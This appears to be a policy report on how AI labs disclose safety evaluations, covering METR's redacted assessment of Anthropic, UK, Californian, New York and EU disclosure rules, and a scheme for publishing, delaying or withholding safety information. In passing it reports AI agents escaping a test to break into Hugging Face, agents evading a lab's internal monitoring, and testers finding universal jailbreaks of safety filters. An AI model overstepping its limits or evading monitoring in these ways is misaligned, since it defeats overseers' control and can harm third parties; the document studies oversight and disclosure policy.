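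The Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the terms for publication. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

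In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What the lab could remove or change | Delay or veto |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February–March 2026 | Non-public information about itself | No veto, but a silent exit; one week's notice of the draft |
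| Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026 | Anything in METR's draft | METR signed off the final text |
| Anthropic's employee-like access, from October 2026 | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | No veto |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Any non-public information | METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

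Delaying publication is reasonable when an evaluator finds a gap in a lab's monitoring, because the lab needs time to close the gap before others learn where it is. Software vendors make the same argument about security flaws, and in both cases the delay should have a fixed limit.

In the November assessment, Anthropic had a broader right to redact than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, probably because work on the assessment had begun in August. It isn't clear how many of the November redactions the narrower terms would have allowed.

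### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work. The METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to METR's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, the data also included forecasts for a future model.

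Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given access to them. METR worked from the company's records and what employees said, whereas in the four-company pilot it had tested internal models itself.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when a model became available to most Anthropic employees. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, so the index would rise almost as much in one year as it previously did in two.

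| Basis for the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it is narrower than METR's real uncertainty. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an error, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

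The overall judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade than most real work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted that limit when it described Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's baseline was also a longer period, from March 2024 to October 2025.

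METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

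Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found it hard even to describe some redactions without revealing what they covered. It wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

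The bottlenecks and forecasts are probably the most serious loss. Someone who learns that a lab's progress has doubled in speed will want to know whether anything is likely to slow it down, and they can't tell that from a list of benchmark scores.

Mowshowitz inferred that METR had a stronger argument in private and had published only the one it was free to make. That is plausible, since METR's overall judgement drew on the hidden evidence. But METR found much of this evidence ambiguous, so seeing it might leave readers less certain.

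Even so, the redactions did much less damage than redactions in a lab's own report can do. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, so Anthropic couldn't make an alarming verdict reassuring by cutting the evidence. The verdict is still useful to readers who trust METR's judgement, though readers can't check whether 80% should have been 50%.

Anthropic had more influence over which questions METR could answer. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. An evaluator who has seen redacted evidence can still take it into account, whereas here METR had no finding to consider. The public knows about the missing check only because METR disclosed it.

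### The House of Commons asks for the full report

The redactions soon led to a dispute with British MPs. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety that lists independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in Britain's approach. Nine days later the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic to ask for METR's full assessment by 4 December. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic could instead explain each redaction.

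Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not hand over the full report or the missing passages. White said the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. The letter explained the redactions as a whole, not individually.

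Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for withholding commercial secrets from a publication, but not from a parliamentary committee. Byrne wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. The dispute was unresolved on 5 December, six days before the new deadline.

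Byrne's second request is harder to refuse than the first. Anthropic's stated reason is that competitors could learn from the material, but a confidential copy would reach them only if someone leaked it. The risk of a leak grows with each new reader, and the committee has eleven members as well as staff. Organisations that hold valuable secrets also attract thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believed they got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses.

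Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a technical adviser to the committee read the report at its offices without taking a copy. The adviser could then tell MPs whether the redactions went further than necessary. MPs would probably learn more from that assessment than from the raw metrics.

Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report, but endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

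### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

Anthropic argues for redacted reviews because it can't publish everything. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's usual two reasons, misuse and commercial sensitivity, and says Anthropic wants evaluators to see the private information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. White's letter relied only on commercial sensitivity and the danger of speeding up rivals.

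Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI companies to slow down. Keeping rivals from speeding up fits with that call, but it also protects Anthropic's lead.

Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving a personal view, argued for a different priority in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra thought it was premature to talk of auditing safety claims. Financial auditors check statements against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and labs' claims about this are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra wanted evaluators to investigate the open questions as scientists would and to publish as much of their evidence as possible.

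Outside scientists would then have to trust an evaluator's honesty, but not its judgement on difficult questions. Cotra expected three benefits from this.

First, companies find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information with competitors in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents. More detail in those documents would let one lab copy another's monitoring or alignment training and see whether it worked. Cotra wants rivals to learn from the evidence, which is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's argument.

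The two arguments mostly concern different information, so they conflict less than they seem to. A rival that copies a good monitoring system becomes safer, so redacting safety test results is harder to defend than redacting training metrics, which could help rivals develop AI faster. Some evidence falls into both groups. For example, measuring which bottlenecks still hold back automated research would help the public prepare, but it would also show competitors where to invest.

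The second benefit Cotra describes is that independent scientists could join the debate about safety standards. Without the evidence, they can only comment on other people's conclusions. They would suffer from a loss of control over AI as much as anyone, but would gain much less from faster development than lab employees would.

Third, published evidence lets people judge the reviewers. A lab that could choose its reviewer might prefer a friendly one, and readers who saw only the verdict would have little chance of noticing. Weak work is easier to spot if the reviewer has to explain the evidence and methods.

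The November assessment didn't meet this standard. Cotra had written that a careful reader of METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face break-in could interpret it about as well as Cotra could. For that investigation, METR had published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code. Readers couldn't interpret the November report as well as METR's team could, because the team had seen much more than it could show.

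Cotra had allowed for some redactions to protect intellectual property, and the published part of the assessment was still useful. Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. Other people can check that argument against the assessment and the policy, even if they can't check the underlying figures.

EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Solaiman has some interest in the matter, because Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Still, repeating an evaluation could partly replace publishing the evidence. If a second evaluator read the redacted evidence separately and also estimated a doubling, readers would have less reason to worry that the figure depended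 on METR's judgement. METR's team was not unanimous, so a second team might well disagree.

### An evaluator that needs the lab's goodwill

SE Gyges published a post in September 2026 titled *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Much of the evidence for a sceptical answer is in METR's own disclosures. METR wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the pilot. This reliance was one reason for the silent exit, and it also led METR to set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions.

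METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to the main assessment. Most careful researchers would do the same, even with no relationship to protect. METR's decision to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies is more of a problem. A regulator or a corporate customer would want to know which of the four had the weakest safeguards, and a company that expected to come last in a published comparison would have a strong reason to improve.

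A reader commenting under METR's summary wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." For now, a lab can lose METR's approval and still sell its models, while METR can't do this work without access. That may change as governments and customers come to expect outside reviews.

Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. It took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR's *Updates* reports funding commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026, so METR should be able to manage financially if it loses a lab's goodwill. It is harder to call METR operationally independent when its staff use Anthropic's laptops, offices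 and internal tools.

Evaluators and labs also recruit from the same small group of people. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

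METR has nevertheless published findings that labs can't have welcomed. In May it wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. In October, after an exercise with the nonprofit Redwood Research, it reported several ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. An evaluator beholden to the labs would probably have been gentler. But readers can judge METR only by the criticism it published, and METR confirms that it withheld some.

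METR's reviews may also influence labs in ways the public can't see. In May, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would show sooner than staff surveys whether progress was speeding up. The private version of Anthropic's August risk report included evidence of this kind. The timing is consistent with METR's influence, but Anthropic may have had other reasons for including it.

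### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's new access to that of resident examiners, whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Both kinds of examiner have desks in the building and can talk to staff without waiting for a formal report, but their legal positions are very different.

A US bank can't turn federal examiners away or choose which records they see, and obstructing them is a crime. The examiners' agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its executives. METR, by contrast, can only write about what it finds. Anthropic could refuse requests during the November assessment. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

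Bank supervision also suggests that payment isn't the main obstacle to independence. The agency that examines US national banks gets most of its money from fees those banks pay. But a bank that dislikes a report can't stop paying or withdraw its records. METR took no fee from Anthropic but depends on access that the company gives voluntarily.

However, the public learns more from METR than from bank examiners. Examiners' reports and ratings are normally confidential, and even the bank is not allowed to publish them. Most depositors can accept this because deposit insurance protects their money and the regulator can act on what the examiners find. The public has no such insurance against an AI catastrophe, and METR has no power to make a lab change anything. METR puts pressure on labs mainly by publishing evidence, so redactions harm the public more than confidentiality does in banking.

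Legal powers also help only if officials use them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. The Federal Reserve published the confidential supervisory documents with that review, seven weeks after the bank failed.

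## What laws and agreements require labs to disclose

Frontier labs are only now coming under laws with some of the force of bank supervision. California's law took effect in January 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU's rules in August 2026, and New York's law will take effect in January 2027. All three require labs to publish some safety information and send other information to an authority confidentially.

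| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework; a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | The same | Summaries of the framework and of each model report, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| Only an authority sees | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The same | The full framework and model reports; incident reports |
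| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information |
| Duty to explain redactions | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | The same | None |
| Maximum penalty for a misstatement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

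### Summaries and redactions in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they set danger thresholds, use outside assessors and protect their models' weights. They must follow the framework, and they have 30 days to publish and justify any material change to it. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have to publish little more than a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

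The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack carried out by a model without human supervision, or a model escaping control. A lab that trains a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations does not have to publish a report on it. A state department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions.

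A developer that redacts a document it publishes under the law must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. If this rule applied to Anthropic's February risk report, the line "[Appendix redacted]" alone would probably not satisfy it.

Labs only have to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A lab that leaves an awkward finding out of a summary can argue that it has redacted nothing and owes no explanation. The main protection against this is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's public sentence on how far AI had sped up its research would be hard to judge under this rule, because it gave an accurate best guess but left out the company's doubt.

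A lab also doesn't have to publish anything about a particular model it uses only internally. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but this summary is exempt from the public records law. Anthropic disclosed that Model 2 exists, but SB 53 would have let it keep the model secret from the public.

Earlier drafts of the California law went further. A California Legislature analysis lists late amendments that made the internal assessments confidential, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. According to a California Assembly analysis, another draft required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't require these audits.

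### A regulator in New York

New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act to bring it closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies most of California's rules on publication, redaction and false statements, often word for word.

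The main difference is who supervises the labs. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules, and large developers pay its costs. A large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners. The penalty for not filing, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

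In New York, a lab also needs the office's agreement to change how often it reports on internal risks, whereas in California it can set another reasonable schedule itself. From 2028 the New York office will publish an annual report that may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, apart from trade secrets and other sensitive material. If its staff use that power well, the public could learn more from this report than from any single lab's summary.

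### Europe's full and public versions

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for makers of general-purpose AI to comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the Act. The code's safety rules apply only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed these rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

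The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives officials much more than either American law. By the time a model goes on the market, its developer must normally give the Commission's AI Office a full report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report has to include:

- all test results that matter for understanding the risks, with an account of how the lab ran and scored each test;
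- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the reasons why the lab considers the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the techniques the lab plans to use over the next six months to develop the model further.

Random samples make it harder for a lab to show only its model's best behaviour. The conditions are just as useful, and those for Anthropic's low rating in August should have included a large gain in the models' abilities.

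The public gets far less, because labs publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and they don't have to mark or explain what they remove. The code also has no equivalent of California's ban on misleading the public. However, under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. For a lab with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

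The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that the obligations began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but that the Commission had to wait another year before it could demand information, gain access to a model or order a recall. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Full reports also protect people only if officials have time to read them. In 2025 the chairs of the drafting group endorsed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

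The code gives independent evaluators a right to publish that the jailbreak bounties don't. A lab must give enough outside evaluators free access to its released models, and it can't retaliate when they publish their findings. It can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, or longer if publishing would materially increase the risk. The evaluators must avoid endangering the public and follow the lab's disclosure procedure. The lab chooses them using criteria it publishes, so someone like Barton-Cooper, who reports a jailbreak uninvited, might not qualify.

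### A security custom that became law

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given software makers a much shorter deadline for telling the authorities about attacks. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, within 24 hours. It must provide further information within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users.

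From December 2027, manufacturers must have a coordinated disclosure policy and publish information about a flaw once they have released the update that fixes it. If publishing then would be too risky, they can wait until users have had a chance to install the update. Project Zero and others have followed similar rules for years but have no legal power to impose them.

In 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts objected that it would give governments a list of unpatched flaws that spies and thieves would want. This is a serious drawback, given that the US National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret for more than five years. But the duty to report a flaw applies only once attackers are using it, so at least one attacker already knows about it.

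The Act covers products with digital elements, so it doesn't apply to most chatbots that run only on a lab's own servers. But it shows that a law can require a report once an attack occurs, before anyone has measured the harm, whereas American AI laws mostly require one only after something worse has happened.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers exploit a flaw in a product | 24 hours |
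| RAISE Act, from 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach involving a model | 5 days |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |

Both American laws also require labs to report an incident within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The EU code allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days for a death.

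### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published its investigation in August. The UK Parliament seems to have relied on the press. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She described the break-in as "widely reported" and asked which reporting requirements covered such incidents.

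California's requirement may not have covered the break-in. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident usually involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in apparently caused none of these. It would then count only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The agents were taking a test of cybersecurity rather than deception, so lawyers could argue either way.

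If the incident did count, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The public has no right to see such a report, so outsiders would learn of it only if OpenAI or the state told them. The office will start publishing annual figures in 2027, but it won't name companies, so any lab will be able to suggest that an incident in the total was another lab's. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, but the allegation reported by the Los Angeles Times was inadequate safeguards, not late reporting.

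The EU code fits the case better. The European Commission text explicitly mentions cyberattacks and gives a lab five days to report one after learning that its model was involved. The lab then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. It is less clear whether this covers a model that isn't yet on the European market, although the code refers to a model's whole life cycle. The Commission also couldn't yet enforce the rules in July.

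New York's law had not taken effect, and Britain had no equivalent. The UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions for a hearing on 13 October, including whether the companies accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, bypassed safeguards and signs that human control may be failing. Such a rule would have covered the break-in without requiring proof of injury or catastrophic risk.

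### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal law like SB 53. Instead, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord leaves room for later legislation, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

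The Accord had no deadlines until the White House announced some on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

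None of these commitments requires anyone to publish what the auditors find. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors also have no set date to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then cite its auditor as evidence of safety without showing anyone the results. The auditors will also have no settled rules for auditing an AI safety claim, the problem Cotra described.

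California's SB 53 might make some of this information public. It requires large developers to state how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. Readers would learn that an auditor took part, but not necessarily what it concluded. If a company wrote the Accord's controls into its published framework, it would also be legally bound to follow them, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

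### Testing by the British government

Governments can also test models themselves, if the lab agrees. Ruberry reports that when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British institute in September, people in Britain feared that only Washington would get to review frontier AI. Concern was also growing about a lack of transparency in the Trump administration's AI security framework.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have broken any law. The chairs of the EU drafting group praised the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025 for hiring excellent staff, but noted that it had no regulation to enforce. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because the Commission can now demand access to a model. Five weeks after the refusal became public, Anthropic announced that METR would get access similar to an employee's, so the company was willing to accept close scrutiny, at least from an evaluator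 it had chosen.

### What staff may say, and to whom

Employees often know about a problem before any authority does. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The protection covers only employees who work on assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents and who have reasonable cause to believe their report is true.

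Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made a report. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The EU code treats non-retaliation as one sign of a healthy safety culture. However, its chairs said legal protection for whistleblowers was still limited and called for a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office.

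The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would probably count as covered employees in California. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, and Korbak said that talking to METR was the job.

SB 53 may not protect that kind of communication, whichever account is right. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include outside evaluators, even those the company has invited in. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had raised the same concerns with a manager and could show that doing so contributed to their dismissal.

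Labs have a legitimate reason to control what staff tell outsiders, since an employee could reveal a trade secret or an unfixed flaw to an evaluator who doesn't need to know it. But an employee who isn't sure whether an answer is allowed can stay silent at no personal risk, and the evaluator may never learn that there was more to ask.

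## Which safety information to publish, delay or withhold

An employee who isn't sure what they may tell an evaluator needs to know which information is sensitive, and for how long. The new laws leave most of those decisions to the labs. METR published its views in June 2025, in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, and other groups have drawn up schemes for particular kinds of evidence.

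### Existing proposals

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, based its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) on discussions between experts and its member companies. The Forum would publish a biology test's research question, general method and main findings. Trusted experts would also see the detailed methods and the threat models, which describe how an attack might unfold. Specific flaws and private data would go only to the people responsible for dealing with them. The Forum would widen the audience only when it was highly confident that this was safe.

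*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to measure how far AI is automating AI research and the consequences, and rates how sensitive each measure is. It suggests that governments collect some of the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs publish a summary about the models they use for their own research at least every 90 days and give the details to evaluators and regulators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from what an auditor needs to see. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the auditor's full report. The public would get a summary, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

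All four proposals give the public an outline and a smaller group the details, but their reasons for secrecy differ. The Forum worries about people who want to build weapons, whereas the ratings by Chan and colleagues mostly reflect what rivals might learn and how a company might look. For example, they rate records of AI systems subverting a lab's research as moderately to highly sensitive, partly because the news could undermine confidence in the company's products. That is a sensible prediction of what companies will resist publishing, but protecting confidence that customers might not have if they knew the facts is a poor reason for secrecy.

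The proposals also differ on who decides. Charnock and colleagues leave the choice to labs for now, while Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration.

### Five questions

A lab can ask the same five questions about any piece of safety information:

1. Does the safety claim depend on it? If so, outsiders should trust the claim less while the lab withholds it.
2. Can someone fix the problem if told? That person should hear immediately, whatever the lab decides about publication.
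3. Would attackers learn it anyway? If so, secrecy protects very little. When the worry is competition, the lab can ask this about rivals.
4. Does the sensitivity expire? If so, the lab can set a publication date when it first withholds the information.
5. What is the smallest audience able to check it? A lab that can't tell the public can usually tell these people.

| Kind of information | Default | Smallest audience able to check it | Reason |
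|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and policies | Publish | Any reader | The claim means little without them, and attackers gain almost nothing |
| Test results | Publish | Outside scientists | The claim depends on them, and a score seldom shows how to do harm |
| Test materials | Restrict to named reviewers; publish a few harmless examples | An evaluator who knows the field | Published questions can end up in training data, and some contain dangerous knowledge |
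| Safeguard designs | Restrict to named reviewers; publish what the safeguards cover and how often they fail | Testers who try to get past them | Attackers might not work out the details, which stay sensitive while the safeguard is in use |
| Known flaws | Delay until a fix or a fixed date; restrict the details if no fix exists | Whoever can fix the flaw, and an outsider who can confirm the fix | Most of the sensitivity ends with the fix |
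| Alignment methods | Publish; delay any part that also makes models more capable | Researchers at other labs and universities | Attackers gain little, and other labs can make their models safer |
| Incidents and internal measurements | Delay incidents until the lab has contained them; restrict detailed measurements but publish the overall estimate | An evaluator with access to staff and records | The claim depends on both, but detailed measurements can help rivals |

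A particular result can justify an exception to the default. For example, if a test score points to a flaw that the lab hasn't fixed, the lab should delay publishing the score until it has.

Publishing a policy is also of little use if the policy is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no explanation of how severity would be measured. The scoring involved some judgement, and it covers what companies promise, not what they do. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion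 would have scored 51%, so the gaps aren't all due to immature science.

Some companies had also weakened their commitments without explaining why. Publishing a list of changes, with a reason for each, would help readers tell whether a company was correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment, and it would not help attackers.

### Alignment methods and safeguards

The case for secrecy is much stronger for safeguards than for alignment training, though labs often describe the two together. As Charnock and colleagues argue, knowing that a lab trained its model on a written set of principles usually reveals nothing about how to misuse the model, whereas details of a monitor can expose its weaknesses.

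Withholding either kind of method also denies other labs a protection, and for alignment methods the benefits of secrecy rarely outweigh this harm. The main exceptions are techniques that also make models more capable, and descriptions of deception tests that a future model might learn from. In these cases, the lab can still publish how well the method worked and send the details to other labs' safety teams.

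Safeguard designs can improve without becoming public. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their filters. The testers found ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

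The public can still learn how well a safeguard works. Chan and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, the share of staged sabotage attempts that a lab's monitoring catches. A lab could report that its monitors caught 92 of 100 attempts without revealing what the other eight had in common.

### A jailbreak that works on several labs' models

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on models from four labs. The flaw affects each lab's claim about its safeguards, and each lab can fix only its own model, so the researcher should tell all four on the same day. If one lab hears early and announces a fix, attackers may work out what it blocked and try that on the other three models.

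A disclosure deadline that is reasonable for one lab may be too short when four labs have to fix the same flaw. If each lab has an 80% chance of finishing a fix within 30 days, and they work independently, the chance that all four finish in time is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The researcher could therefore set a date for publishing a general description of the flaw and keep the working prompts private until every lab has fixed it. A slow lab could then keep the prompts secret for longer, but it couldn't stop the public from learning that the flaw existed.

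The general account could include:

- the number of models tested and the number that failed;
- the number of harmful questions and the share that each model answered;
- the dates on which each lab received the report and fixed the flaw;
- the name of whoever confirmed the fixes;
- the type of redaction, such as "prompts and answers, because one model is still vulnerable".

Naming a lab that hasn't fixed the flaw is a harder decision. In its advice on biology tests, the Frontier Model Forum favours naming a vulnerable model that is already public, so that outside experts can help, but withholding the name if the flaw could significantly increase biological risk. The researcher could first warn a government agency or a coordinator such as CERT/CC, then name the lab if it has ignored the report by the deadline. The name alone would save attackers little work, since they can already try their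 own jailbreaks on any public model, but it would give customers a reason to complain or leave.

If one of the models has downloadable weights, the prompts may remain sensitive indefinitely. The researcher could still publish the general account and a hash commitment to the prompts.

### A trial of help with biological weapons

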